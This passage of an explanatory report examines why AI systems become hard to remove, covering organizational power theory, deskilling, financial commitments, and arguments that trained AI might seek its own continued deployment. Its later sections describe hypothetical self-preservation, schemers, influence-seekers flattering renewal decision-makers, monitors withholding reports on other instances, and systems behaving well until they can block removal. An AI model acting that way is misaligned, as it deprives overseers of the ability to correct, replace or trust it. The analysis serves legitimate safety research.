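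Hosts may also have time to prepare. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organizations than on the technology. If they are right, hosts can decide how much work to hand over and keep alternatives ready before they rely on a system. Kapoor and his colleagues don't assume that institutions will manage this unaided, and they call for institutional reform. Slow change can also work against the host, since a bank that took five years to reorganize around an AI system may need years to undo the change.

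The argument from competition is strongest for ordinary tasks that several models do well. On the freelance projects, Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra, which had a success rate of 20.8%. A firm that uses the better model for work that rival models usually fail at can't replace it so easily. Customers may also depend on a supplier's other tools. OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder, a tool for assembling AI agents, to close on November 30, 2026, and directed customers to other OpenAI products. A customer that had built its procedures in Agent Builder could change supplier, but it would have to rebuild those procedures as well as its connection to a model.

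Competition also doesn't help a host that needs to stop using AI for a task altogether. If every available model had the same dangerous fault, switching suppliers would not solve the bank's problem. The bank would need people who could do the work, or it would have to leave the work undone.

Researchers could help settle the disagreement by comparing hosts that have used an AI system for one, three and five years, and measuring how long each takes to replace it and how much work goes undone in the meantime. If competition keeps systems easy to replace, the five-year users should switch about as easily as the one-year users doing similar work. If switching is much harder for the five-year users, hosts are losing the practical ability to stop their systems while keeping the formal right to do so.

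Cases in which a host found a serious fault would be even more revealing, provided that researchers also counted the hosts that kept the system running. Removals of a whole supplier, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude, are more useful here than routine retirements because the host can't switch to the same supplier's next model. The most informative cases would be those in which no rival could take over the work and the host had to decide whether to manage without the system.

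## The view that systems become hard to remove without wanting to be

Supporters of the structural view expect AI systems to end up in self-preserving roles, whether or not the systems have goals. In a self-preserving role, doing the job in the normal way makes its holder harder to remove. For example, a payroll clerk who alone understands her company's pension rules is hard to dismiss, even if she would be glad to go. Supporters also expect entrenchment, meaning that removing a system becomes more burdensome until the people entitled to remove it hesitate or fail to do so. This view does not depend on what happens inside the model, and much of the evidence therefore comes from organizations that had no AI.

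### Why some departments have more say than others

In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), Hickson, Hinings and colleagues tried to explain why some departments of a company have more say than others by looking at how the company divides its work rather than at its managers' personalities. They argued that a department gains power if it copes with uncertainty for the others, if it is central to the company's work, and if nobody else could easily do what it does. A department is more central the more other departments rely on it and the faster the company's output would suffer if it stopped.

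A department gains power by reducing uncertainty for others, not merely by facing it. Suppose demand for a brewery's beer swings from month to month. A sales department that passes these swings on to the production line is a nuisance. If it wins steady orders from supermarkets instead, the production manager can plan ahead and has a good reason to listen when the sales department wants something.

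In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, Hickson recalls that his team tested the theory on small breweries and then on packaging factories because these firms all had the same easily understood departments. Hinings and colleagues published the results in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (1974). Across seven firms, no single condition was closely related to power, but together the conditions explained it. Coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by being hard to replace. The number of links to other departments mattered least.

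Seven manufacturers are a narrow basis for a general theory, and later support is mixed. According to *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams* (1981), executives had more power if they dealt with the main demand that their industry placed on the firm. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that the theory was still open to the kind of criticism made of earlier contingency models, which others had accused of neglecting power processes. A list of conditions for having power doesn't explain how a department came to meet them.

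Suppose an airline uses an AI system to rebuild its crew rosters after storms. The system deals with one of the airline's worst uncertainties. Gate staff, hotels and payroll all depend on the new rosters, and without new rosters, flights stop within hours. The airline can manage without the system if it still employs twenty human schedulers, but if they have left, the system meets every condition in the theory. Another AI system that drafts the staff newsletter meets none of the conditions, and the airline could drop it tomorrow even if it runs on a more capable model.

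The comparison with a department is imperfect, because the people in a department can ask for a bigger budget. The supplier gains bargaining power here, as it did with the insurer whose claims handlers had left. The airline's operations managers gain it too, because they run the system and know more about it than anyone else in the company, and they may well oppose removing it.

### The only people allowed to repair the machines

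Hickson's team developed an idea from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied France's state tobacco monopoly in the 1950s. Kuty (1997), in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*, retells the case in detail. The monopoly ran 14 factories from an office in Paris. A workshop had 60 to 120 production workers (mostly women), about a dozen maintenance workers, and a head who was formally in charge of production.

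Rules from Paris covered almost everything, including output targets, the assignment of people to machines by seniority, and whom a factory could hire. Production workers lost pay if they fell below 85% of the target, whatever the cause. Machines often broke down and only maintenance workers were allowed to repair them, but no rule set how soon they had to come.

A production worker's wages therefore depended on the maintenance workers, and her boss couldn't help her. The maintenance workers guarded this position by hiding the machines' plans, teaching each other repair tricks by word of mouth, and objecting strongly if a workshop head tried to fix something. Many workshop heads were furious with them, yet a third refused to answer when researchers asked how competent the maintenance workers were. Crozier's best-known conclusion was that the maintenance workers held the power in the factory.

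Kuty notes that some workshop heads might have repaired the machines just as well. The maintenance workers were hard to replace partly because a rule forbade it. A host organization could put an AI system in the same position with a similar rule. If a health insurer pays only for treatments that a particular AI system has coded, the hospital can't use its clerks instead, even if they still know how to code by hand.

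Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, describes how power grows around whatever the rules leave uncertain. More rules don't necessarily reduce this power, because the few things they fail to cover become more valuable. He also defined a bureaucratic organization as one that "cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors". When a rule fails in such an organization, people make it more detailed. A host might similarly respond to a faulty AI system by adding a form for reporting errors, a team to review the forms and a weekly meeting about the team's findings, until several people's jobs depend on the system.

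Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, explains that a "strategy" in Crozier's sense is reconstructed by the researcher, and that the people pursuing it are rarely conscious of it. The maintenance workers may not have intended all this, and Crozier blamed the rules of the factory more than anyone's character. This fits the structural view only in part, because the workers had wages and status to protect, and somebody had to hide those plans. An AI system without goals won't hide anything, so a host that wants to write down how the work is done should meet less resistance from the system than managers in Paris would have met from the maintenance workers. The supplier may still keep the model's inner workings secret for its own reasons.

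### Departments that bring in money

Salancik and Pfeffer, who studied resource dependence between firms, also studied the power of departments at the University of Illinois. In 1974, they reported that a department's power was most closely related to its ability to win outside grants and contracts, followed closely by its national prestige and the relative size of its graduate program. Powerful departments also tended to get more money from the university's own budget. Budget shares followed power more closely than they followed workload, national rank or faculty size, so a department that taught many students could still do badly in the budget.

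These are correlations, and being powerful may help a department win grants. The pattern may also depend on how much money there is. Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, found that bargaining between coalitions was easiest to detect in a university's budget when resources were relatively scarce.

An AI developer has a similar problem in dividing up its chips. The team behind the best-selling product can argue that its work pays for everyone else's. With more chips, it can serve more customers, earn more and make a stronger case the next year. A safety team that wants to withdraw the product has no revenue to cite. If developers resemble the University of Illinois, this disadvantage should matter most when chips are scarce. Revenue protects the product line rather than any one model version, since a version loses its claim to chips as soon as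 its successor earns as much.

### How a host loses the ability to do without a system

The airline can reach this position through a series of sensible decisions. In the first year, its twenty schedulers check every roster the system proposes. They find few mistakes, so in the second year they approve most rosters unread. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that decision support turns into "delegated judgement" once a system routinely proposes actions with plausible reasons for them. Park draws on economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. The schedulers keep formal authority because they still sign the rosters, but the system has chosen which options they see.

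Meanwhile, the schedulers get less practice. The best-known evidence that this can matter comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI to point out possible growths. The 19 doctors were experienced, and afterward they performed some examinations with the AI and some without.

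The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier rate had continued, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

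Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so the patients or working conditions may have changed between the two periods. The centers were also busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations, including those with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below the earlier rate without it. A decline in unaided skill doesn't easily explain that, unless the doctors had also become less attentive when the AI was on. The study was too short to show whether the decline would last. The centers could also still perform colonoscopies without AI, so the study is evidence about only one step towards entrenchment.

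The effects of losing people and losing practice multiply. Suppose a bad storm requires 600 roster changes in a day, and an airline has twenty practised schedulers who can each make 40. Together they can make 800, which is enough. Three years later, four schedulers remain, and each can make only 25 changes a day because they rarely do it by hand. Together they can make 100, so the airline has lost seven eighths of its capacity after losing four fifths of its schedulers.

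Other parts of the company adapt to the system too, much as the insurer's payment software did. The airline's agreement with the pilots' union refers to the system's fatigue score, and the training manual no longer explains how to build a roster. Finally, the airline gives up its fallbacks, canceling the license for its old software and ending the annual exercise in manual scheduling, which was expensive and had always seemed unnecessary.

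The airline may hope to correct a fault without removing anything, but a customer can change a commercial model only so far. Park models this limit as a budget for how far instructions can move a system from its usual recommendations. Suppose the system recommends option B over option A with probability p when the instructions are neutral. To bring it to the point where it is equally likely to recommend either, the budget must be at least:

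κ = ½ ln(0.5 / p) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats. The required budget is 0.51 nats if the system recommends B 90% of the time, 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 nats at 99.9%. Suppose the roster system usually recommends delaying flights rather than cancelling them, and the airline wants more cancellations so that crews can rest. With a budget of 1 nat, better instructions could reverse a 90% preference for delays but not a 99% one.

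To see whether such limits exist in practice, Park gave models 20 two-option business decisions and varied the circumstances. A version of Meta's Llama model with alignment training, which steers a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm, changed its recommendations much less readily than a version without it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were at least comparably rigid, though Park could not compare them with versions without alignment training. Some of this rigidity is useful because it stops customers from talking a model into giving dangerous advice. But a host that can't correct a fault through instructions has to tolerate it, persuade the supplier to fix it, or replace the system, which by this point is expensive.

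It may also be unclear who could order the replacement. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, gives the example of a lending AI system. The technology team runs it, the compliance team interprets the regulations, lawyers handle liability, another team manages the data and operational managers apply the results. Frimpong suggests that regulation can add committees that divide authority further, while practical control passes to outside suppliers. Frimpong has not tested this hypothesis, and regulation could just as well require a bank to name one person with the power to stop the system.

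### From one organization to a society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the structural argument to whole societies. It points out that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do more of this work, institutions can function with less human participation, and people lose some of the influence that came with being needed.

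When a country gets most of its income from oil, its government depends less on taxing its citizens' work, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government funded by taxes on AI companies could end up in a similar position. Citizens might still vote, but they could no longer withhold much that the government needs. Kulveit and colleagues also expect trouble in one area to spread to others, for example when companies use profits from AI to influence laws. Competition can cause all this without any AI system seeking power, if organizations that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.

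In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the path from ordinary dependence on AI to permanent disempowerment into steps that each need their own evidence. People hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence over the results, and then lose any realistic way of getting that influence back. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as permanent disempowerment only if the loss is permanent. They stress that "delegation alone does not establish this endpoint", since people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system and institutions that can change the arrangement.

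Studies of firms and doctors are relevant to the early steps at most. An airline that can't schedule its crews without AI has lost something important, but its government can still regulate it, its customers can fly with someone else, and its owners can hire and train schedulers. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues becomes much stronger if most airlines, their regulators and the schools that train schedulers all come to depend on AI at the same time, because few people would then be left who could teach the airline to do the work again. At present this is mostly a forecast. The oil comparison is also imperfect, because citizens could own shares in AI companies or tax them to fund education.

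### Money that depends on systems running

Developers and their investors have financial reasons to keep AI systems in use. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The count covers data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their operations bring in.

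Much of the money is borrowed. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread. Lenders expect repayment whether or not a system turns out to be safe, and share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

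Long commitments to pay for chips change the decision to stop a system because the developer owes the money even if the chips stand idle. In a hypothetical case, a system earns $5 billion a year, its chips cost $6 billion, and it has another $0.5 billion in costs that would end if it stopped. The table shows the developer's annual result in billions of dollars.

| | Keep the system running | Stop it |
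|---|---|---|
| Developer can cancel the chip rental | 5 − 6 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 0 |
| Developer must pay for the chips anyway | 5 − 6 − 0.5 = −1.5 | −6 |

If the developer can cancel the rental, it should close this loss-making system. If it can't, it loses $4.5 billion less by running the system than by stopping it. Suppose the developer then discovers a fault that it expects to cost $3 billion a year in compensation. It would now lose $4.5 billion by keeping the system, which is still less than the $6 billion it would lose by stopping it. If the harm falls on people who can't claim compensation, the developer may leave the fault out of its calculation.

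But the developer can use the same chips for another model. If a safer model would earn $4 billion with the same other costs, the developer would lose only $2.5 billion by running it, and should switch. Long commitments therefore give a developer a much stronger reason to keep its chips in use than to protect a particular model version. These commitments matter most when a fault affects every model the developer could run, or when a regulator wants the developer to stop running powerful models altogether.

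Investors can also push towards caution. A serious accident could drive away customers and bring lawsuits, and lenders to a heavily indebted company could lose a lot as a result. This pressure should help when the danger is obvious and the developer would bear most of the losses. It helps less when the company has to weigh an uncertain danger against an interest payment it knows is due.

### Whose incentive is it?

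Some people object to calling any of this an incentive of the AI system. They think the incentives belong to companies, and that talking about what an AI gains by staying in use draws attention away from the people who actually gain. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), warned that people blame computers for harm that other people caused. She also criticised software companies for claiming ownership of their programs while denying responsibility for what the programs do.

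Most of the evidence for the structural view fits this objection well. The roster system's supplier collects the fees, and the developer pays for the chips. A model version receives nothing for being useful, and its developer will retire it when a newer one is cheaper to run. If the supplier secretly replaced the roster model with a different one that worked equally well, everyone with a reason to keep the product would still have that reason. A system that pursues nothing also has no incentives in the formal sense of Everitt and colleagues, since it has no score to improve.

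When a system without goals of its own is hard to remove, someone who examines the supplier's incentives is much more likely to find the cause than someone who spends years studying the model. Examining those incentives means reading the contract, asking who has to pay for accidents, and checking whether the customer can take its data elsewhere.

The supplier's incentives don't fully explain entrenchment either. The company that made the colonoscopy AI had no obvious reason to want doctors to become worse at working without it. The airline's managers cancelled the manual exercise to save money, and they might have done so even if the supplier had advised against it. A system can become entrenched without anyone, including the supplier, wanting it to. A regulator who looks only for a company that deliberately made its customers dependent would miss these cases and understate the responsibility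 of the host's managers.

Saying that a system stays in place because of its role is therefore clearer than saying it has an incentive to stay. Responsibility remains with the people who designed the role, sold the product and allowed the alternatives to disappear. If some AI systems do pursue their own continued use, that would be an additional cause of entrenchment, and the companies would still be responsible for deploying them.

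### Organizations drop useful tools all the time

The obvious objection to the structural view is that companies may abandon AI systems just as they abandoned typewriters, fax machines and a large number of software packages, many of which people once considered essential. Employees complained for a few months and then got used to the replacements.

Most AI systems will probably be easy to remove. Strategic contingencies theory itself implies that a tool is easy to drop if little depends on it or something else can do its job, which is true of the newsletter system and thousands of others. The structural view is plausible only for systems like the airline's, where work would stop quickly without the system and nobody else could take over.

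The abandoned tools are a poor guide to those systems. Companies gave up fax machines because they had email, and they did not go back to sending letters by courier. The clients who changed advertising agencies also found a replacement, but an airline that returned to scheduling by hand would not have one.

Another version of the objection is that organizations keep what is useful and drop what isn't, so a system that stays in place probably deserves to. Salancik and Pfeffer partly agree. In *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, they argue that political power helps align an organization with the reality it faces, but that formal authority, regulations and management information systems tend to shield it from that reality. An airline's roster system could well be an example. Managers will judge it partly by its own figures if it also produces the monthly report on delays, and the union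 agreement will require its fatigue score even if a better one exists.

AI might also make it much easier to switch from one AI system to another. A capable model could read the old system's records, rewrite the software that connects it to the hotels and draft a new training manual, work that would have taken a team of people months. This would help less if the airline wanted to stop using AI for rosters, because a manual can't replace twenty schedulers with recent practice at rebuilding them.

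## The view that AI systems will come to act for their own continued use

The airline's roster system could become hard to remove even if it pursues no goal. Some AI safety researchers expect capable systems to act to stay in use, and they give two arguments that are easy to confuse. The instrumental argument is that a system that already has a goal can seldom reach it after being stopped, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped. The selection argument is that a developer keeps strengthening whatever behavior earned good scores, and may end up with a system that seeks good scores, or continued use, for their own sake.

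### Staying in operation as a means to an end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care, because it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that survival, unchanged goals and extra resources are useful for achieving a very wide range of final goals, so agents with little else in common should tend to pursue them, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. By this reasoning, an airline roster system whose only goal was punctual flights would still have a reason to keep its contract and obtain more compute.

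Bostrom noted exceptions to this argument. An agent doesn't need to survive if something else will pursue its goal, so the argument applies differently to instances and versions. A running instance that wants flights to be punctual next year loses nothing when its session ends if other instances want the same. A model version has little reason to resist a successor that shares its goals, but a strong reason to resist one that doesn't. An instance that wants only to finish today's roster also gains nothing from a contract for next quarter.

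*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) formalized part of this argument. In a small example of the reasoning, an agent can reach one final state by shutting down or any of three others by staying on. Four different scores can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, each representing a possible goal. The shutdown state gets the top score in 6 of them, so staying on is the best choice for the other 18, or three quarters of these goals. With 99 other final states instead of three, staying on would be the best choice for 99% of possible goals.

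The theorems hold only if the agent knows exactly what state it is in and always chooses the best action, and if its surroundings have the kind of symmetry that lets us swap scores between states. The agent must also care about where it ends up in the long run. Suppose it gets 1 point for stopping when asked or 0.2 points for each day it keeps running, and values each day at a fraction γ of the day before. Running indefinitely is worth 0.2 / (1 − γ) points. That is 0.4 points if γ is 0.5, so the agent stops, and 2 points if γ is 0.9, so it keeps running.

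The word "most" is also weaker than it sounds, because the theorems count every assignment of scores equally, while developers don't choose goals at random. If a developer manages to make stopping on request the agent's top-scoring outcome, the 99 alternatives don't matter. The instrumental argument describes what an agent would do under most possible goals, so applying it to a real system requires knowing which goals training produces.

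### How training could favor systems that seek selection

The selection argument is a proposed answer to that question. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

The behavioral selection model is a way of predicting what remains after this process. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions. A cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any trash it sees. If reaching for trash earns reward, training strengthens that pattern. A pattern counts as a motivation if it favors actions that it predicts will bring about some outcome, even one as small as a closing bracket in a line of code.

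To find out which patterns training favors, we draw a causal graph of what each pattern's actions lead to. For a coding agent, the main path looks like this:

pattern → actions → tests passed and grader's approval → reward → "I have influence through deployment" → later effects on the world

Deployment is the period in which the AI does useful work, and "I" refers to the pattern. A pattern's fitness is how much its actions cause it to have influence during deployment.

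A pattern's fitness can depend on what the system can do. For example, a pattern might lead the system to try to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If the system can edit the file without affecting the reward used in training, it will do so, and training won't strengthen the pattern. If it can't edit the file, it can only raise the recorded reward by passing more tests, and training will then strengthen the pattern.

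Three classes of motivation are highly fit. Fitness-seekers aim at influence through deployment, or at something that closely causes it, such as reward, and need no further goal. Schemers seek deployment as a means to a later result, such as having a great deal of power in twenty years. The third class is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering users, that together earn about as much reward as seeking reward would. Both arguments apply to schemers, because their instrumental reasoning leads to behavior that training then strengthens.

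*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes several kinds of fitness-seeker. One kind seeks reward on the current task. Another, the deployment influence-seeker, tries to be the one doing the work after training, even if it must give up reward.

Developers might use what Redwood Research calls an honest test to distinguish an AI that cares only about current reward from one that seeks influence. In an isolated setting, the developer truthfully offers the AI a high reward for a harmful or useless action. The AI that cares only about current reward should accept, even knowing that the developer may then decline to deploy it, while the influence-seeker should refuse. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, which it may not if developers have tricked it before.

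Removing the systems that fail such a test can therefore leave those that are harder to find. In an invented example, 100 training runs produce 60 reward-seekers, 10 influence-seekers and 30 systems with the motives the developer intended. A test that catches every reward-seeker and nothing else leaves 40 systems. The developer is much better off, because the share with unwanted motives has fallen from 70% to 25%, but repeating the test won't find the 10 influence-seekers. Redwood Research worries most about developers who keep training a system until it passes, because this may teach the system to disbelieve the offer or to seek deployment instead. A developer racing its competitors may still prefer this to deploying a visibly flawed system or falling behind.

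### Which motives are likely?

Training on varied tasks should favor general motives, because seeking reward is reinforced across tasks, while a narrower habit is reinforced only where it works. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough diversity, reward-seeking reasoning dominates by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. How far this carries over to real models is uncertain. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated an experiment on reward-seeking with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

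Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs some extra reasoning, roughly "seek deployment only while it serves my long-term goal". If seeking deployment always serves that goal during training, the system never uses the "only while" condition and may lose it. It would then seek deployment without a further purpose.

But training may select for behavior too weakly for any of these arguments to be conclusive. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have raised their reward, and much of their behavior still comes from the human text they first learned from. The behavioral selection model also largely leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it thinks about them or reads notes that other instances have left in a shared memory. If AI systems do much of this while in use, their motives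 at the end of training could be a poor guide to their motives a year later.

### Adding a customer who can renew

The published causal graph has no place for a paying customer. Adding one is a fairly natural extension for systems that depend on a host's fees. Suppose the developer of the roster system sells it to many airlines, each of which decides every quarter whether to renew. The developer then trains the next version on records from the accounts that renewed. The graph gains a second path:

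pattern → actions → airline satisfied, or unable to leave → renewal → records used in training → influence in the next version

Renewal changes which patterns the next version contains only if it affects training. Otherwise, it just keeps the current version in use and pays the supplier.

Suppose an AI system builds rosters for airlines, and 20% of its records lack a note explaining how it built the roster. Airlines with these records renew 90% of the time, perhaps because their staff can't take over the work, and the others renew 70% of the time. Airlines that renew then account for 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74% of the records. If the next version is trained only on those records, 0.18 / 0.74, or 24.3%, of its training records lack a note. If each new version reproduces the proportions in its training records and the renewal rates stay the same, 76% of records will lack a note after ten rounds,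 even though nobody at the developer decided to discourage notes.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general formula for such changes. It turns out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average level across generations:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average level of a trait in the model's outputs, and s is the amount of the trait in one output. The weight ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait become more likely. The last term covers changes in the trait score of a given output. It is zero for any trait we can score from the text alone, such as whether a record lacks a note, because the text of a given output doesn't change. In the roster example, ω is 0.9 / 0.74 = 1.216 for records without notes,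 so the covariance is 0.2 × 1.216 − 0.2 = 0.043, which matches the rise from 20% to 24.3%.

The covariance is the same whether missing notes cause airlines to renew or merely accompany something else the airlines like, such as fast answers. Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker" for a trait that spreads in the second way, without the reward targeting it.

One experiment demonstrated the effect by training a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, but the model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not it followed the hint. After 100 training steps, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The Price equation closely predicted the measured change. A weak model that can't do the arithmetic does better by copying a hint that is right half the time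 than by guessing among four options, so agreeing with the user spread along with correct answers. A stronger model that could do the arithmetic might not have learned this.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a similar framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that a developer can change the pressure that causes a bad trait instead of suppressing its symptoms. In the roster example, the developer could include records from airlines that left, or give extra weight to those with good notes.

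A hitchhiking trait is not yet a motivation. If airlines came to want notes, a system that leaves them out from habit would keep doing so, while a system that seeks renewal would start writing excellent ones as soon as it learned of the change.

### When AI systems design their successors

So far, people have run the training that produces AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI programs design their own descendants and people decide which descendants get compute. A program's fitness is the amount of compute people give to its descendants. People do not control the designs, which follow mechanically from each program's code.

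In biology, mutations are mostly small, and lineages can return to earlier forms. AI designs could change radically in one generation, so Harris represents them as an infinite branching tree in which no program ever appears twice. The population then changes according to

y(t + 1) = QF y(t)

where y lists how much of each program there is, F multiplies each by its fitness, and Q gives the probability that one program will design another.

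A program's immediate success is a poor guide to its long-run share. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's line leads 3 to 2 after one generation but trails 3 to 16 after four. Harris calls the long-run average growth rate of a program's line its lineage exponent, here 1 for A and 2 for B, and proves that a line with a persistently lower exponent shrinks toward zero relative to its rival.

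Fitness might not rise, since every program might design something slightly worse than itself. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. Programs with high fitness aren't necessarily good for people. If people allocate compute partly on impressions, and deceiving them adds to fitness in the same way as real ability, evolution selects for both deception and ability. For example, a program with a true score of 7 that appears to score 10 will get more compute than an honest program that scores 8.

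Harris suggests allocating compute by objective performance on well-defined tasks, so that impressing people brings no advantage. That would be hard for an airline or a bank, which renews contracts partly because its managers are happy with the service.

The model also assumes that people remain free to set fitness. If hosts can no longer manage without a line of systems, they cannot in practice set its fitness to zero, and people lose part of their control over the population the equations describe. Harris leaves out programs that communicate with each other or adapt their designs to what people do. A schemer would do that, so the theory probably understates what capable systems could do to keep their line in use.

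### What a system seeking continued use would do in an organization

These theories predict the following behaviors, but finding one of them in a company would not by itself show that an AI system wanted anything.

| What the system seeks | Before a renewal decision | If honestly offered high reward for open misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current task | Scores as well as it can, even if this hurts renewal | Takes the offer |
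| Continued deployment | Pleases whoever decides on renewal | Refuses |
| A long-term goal that deployment serves | Pleases that person too, unless it sees a better route to its goal | Probably refuses |
| A mixture of narrower aims | Repeats what earned reward in similar situations | Depends on the mixture |

At the airline, a system that acted to get its contract renewed would focus mostly on the operations director, who signs it. It might fix delays that appear in the director's monthly report before tiring shifts that only the crews notice. Often it would do good work, because that is usually the easiest way to keep a contract. The motive would therefore be hard to detect as long as the director's interests matched the airline's.

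The system could also try to become the only one able to make the airline's rosters. It could refuse to explain them, but somebody might complain. A more capable system would recommend ending the annual exercise in manual scheduling and cite the money saved. The airline's managers decided to end the exercise without any such advice, so an investigator couldn't tell much about the system's motives from the recommendation alone.

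How a model version would respond to being replaced depends on whether it seeks influence for itself or wants the product line to continue. In the first case, it would gain by exaggerating its replacement's faults. In the second, it might help the replacement and criticize rival suppliers. A version asked to monitor another instance of itself might not report misconduct, in case a report ended the deployment of both. Redwood Research thinks this is possible for systems that seek influence but unlikely for those that seek only current reward, since the monitor can earn reward by reporting.

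The airline could learn more by changing the terms of renewal. If it announced that it would renew only if two human schedulers could take over for a week, a system that sought renewal would have good reason to train them. As with the trading agent that falsified its accounts, the harm depends on which behavior can lead to renewal. But this remedy works only while the airline can still refuse to renew. Redwood Research worries that an influence-seeker would behave well while people could remove it, then prevent them from removing it once it was powerful enough.

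### Can training produce systems that accept oversight?

The most direct objection is that developers can train systems to accept being stopped. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. When aims conflict, the company wants Claude to generally give priority to safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Its reason is that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Even a system with good values could accept this reason, since it can't be sure by introspection that its values are good.

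There is some evidence that this kind of training also affects behavior in situations it does not cover. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to encourage beneficial traits, including truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the improvements persisted when people tried to make the models misbehave. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one of OpenAI's open models but got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their synthetic training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

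Those who fear schemers and influence-seekers reply that such systems would also score well on a test of corrigibility, since failing it could end their deployment. The reply is logically sound, but people could make it about any amount of good behavior, so it needs independent evidence that such motives arise. Developers might get that evidence by testing what a system does when it has no reason to expect consequences, or by studying its internal computations directly.

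The rest of the reward also affects whether a model's acceptance of oversight survives training. If disobeying an instruction sometimes earns a higher score, each such case makes the model slightly more likely to disobey. Redwood Research thinks inoculation prompting can help, although it doesn't guarantee success. The developer tells the model during training that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable, so a model that exploits the test isn't learning to disobey.

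### Do the numbers favor scheming?

Some people argue that scheming is likely because an enormous number of long-term goals would lead to it, while only a few motives match what the developer intended. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would imply that trained networks should fail on new data, because most of the possible networks that fit the training data do. Trained networks often do well on new data because training doesn't choose among the possible networks with equal probability.

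As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals, each with a 0.01% chance of arising, and one intended motive with a 50% chance. The scheming goals are far more numerous, but their combined chance is only 10%. The same caution applies to using Turner and colleagues' result to predict what training will produce, since it also counts possible goals.

The case for expecting fitness-seekers is that one simple motive works across many tasks and training strengthens it in each of them. This is a better argument than one based on counting, though researchers still have to measure how strong the effect is in the training that developers use.

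### When an agent gains by letting people stop it

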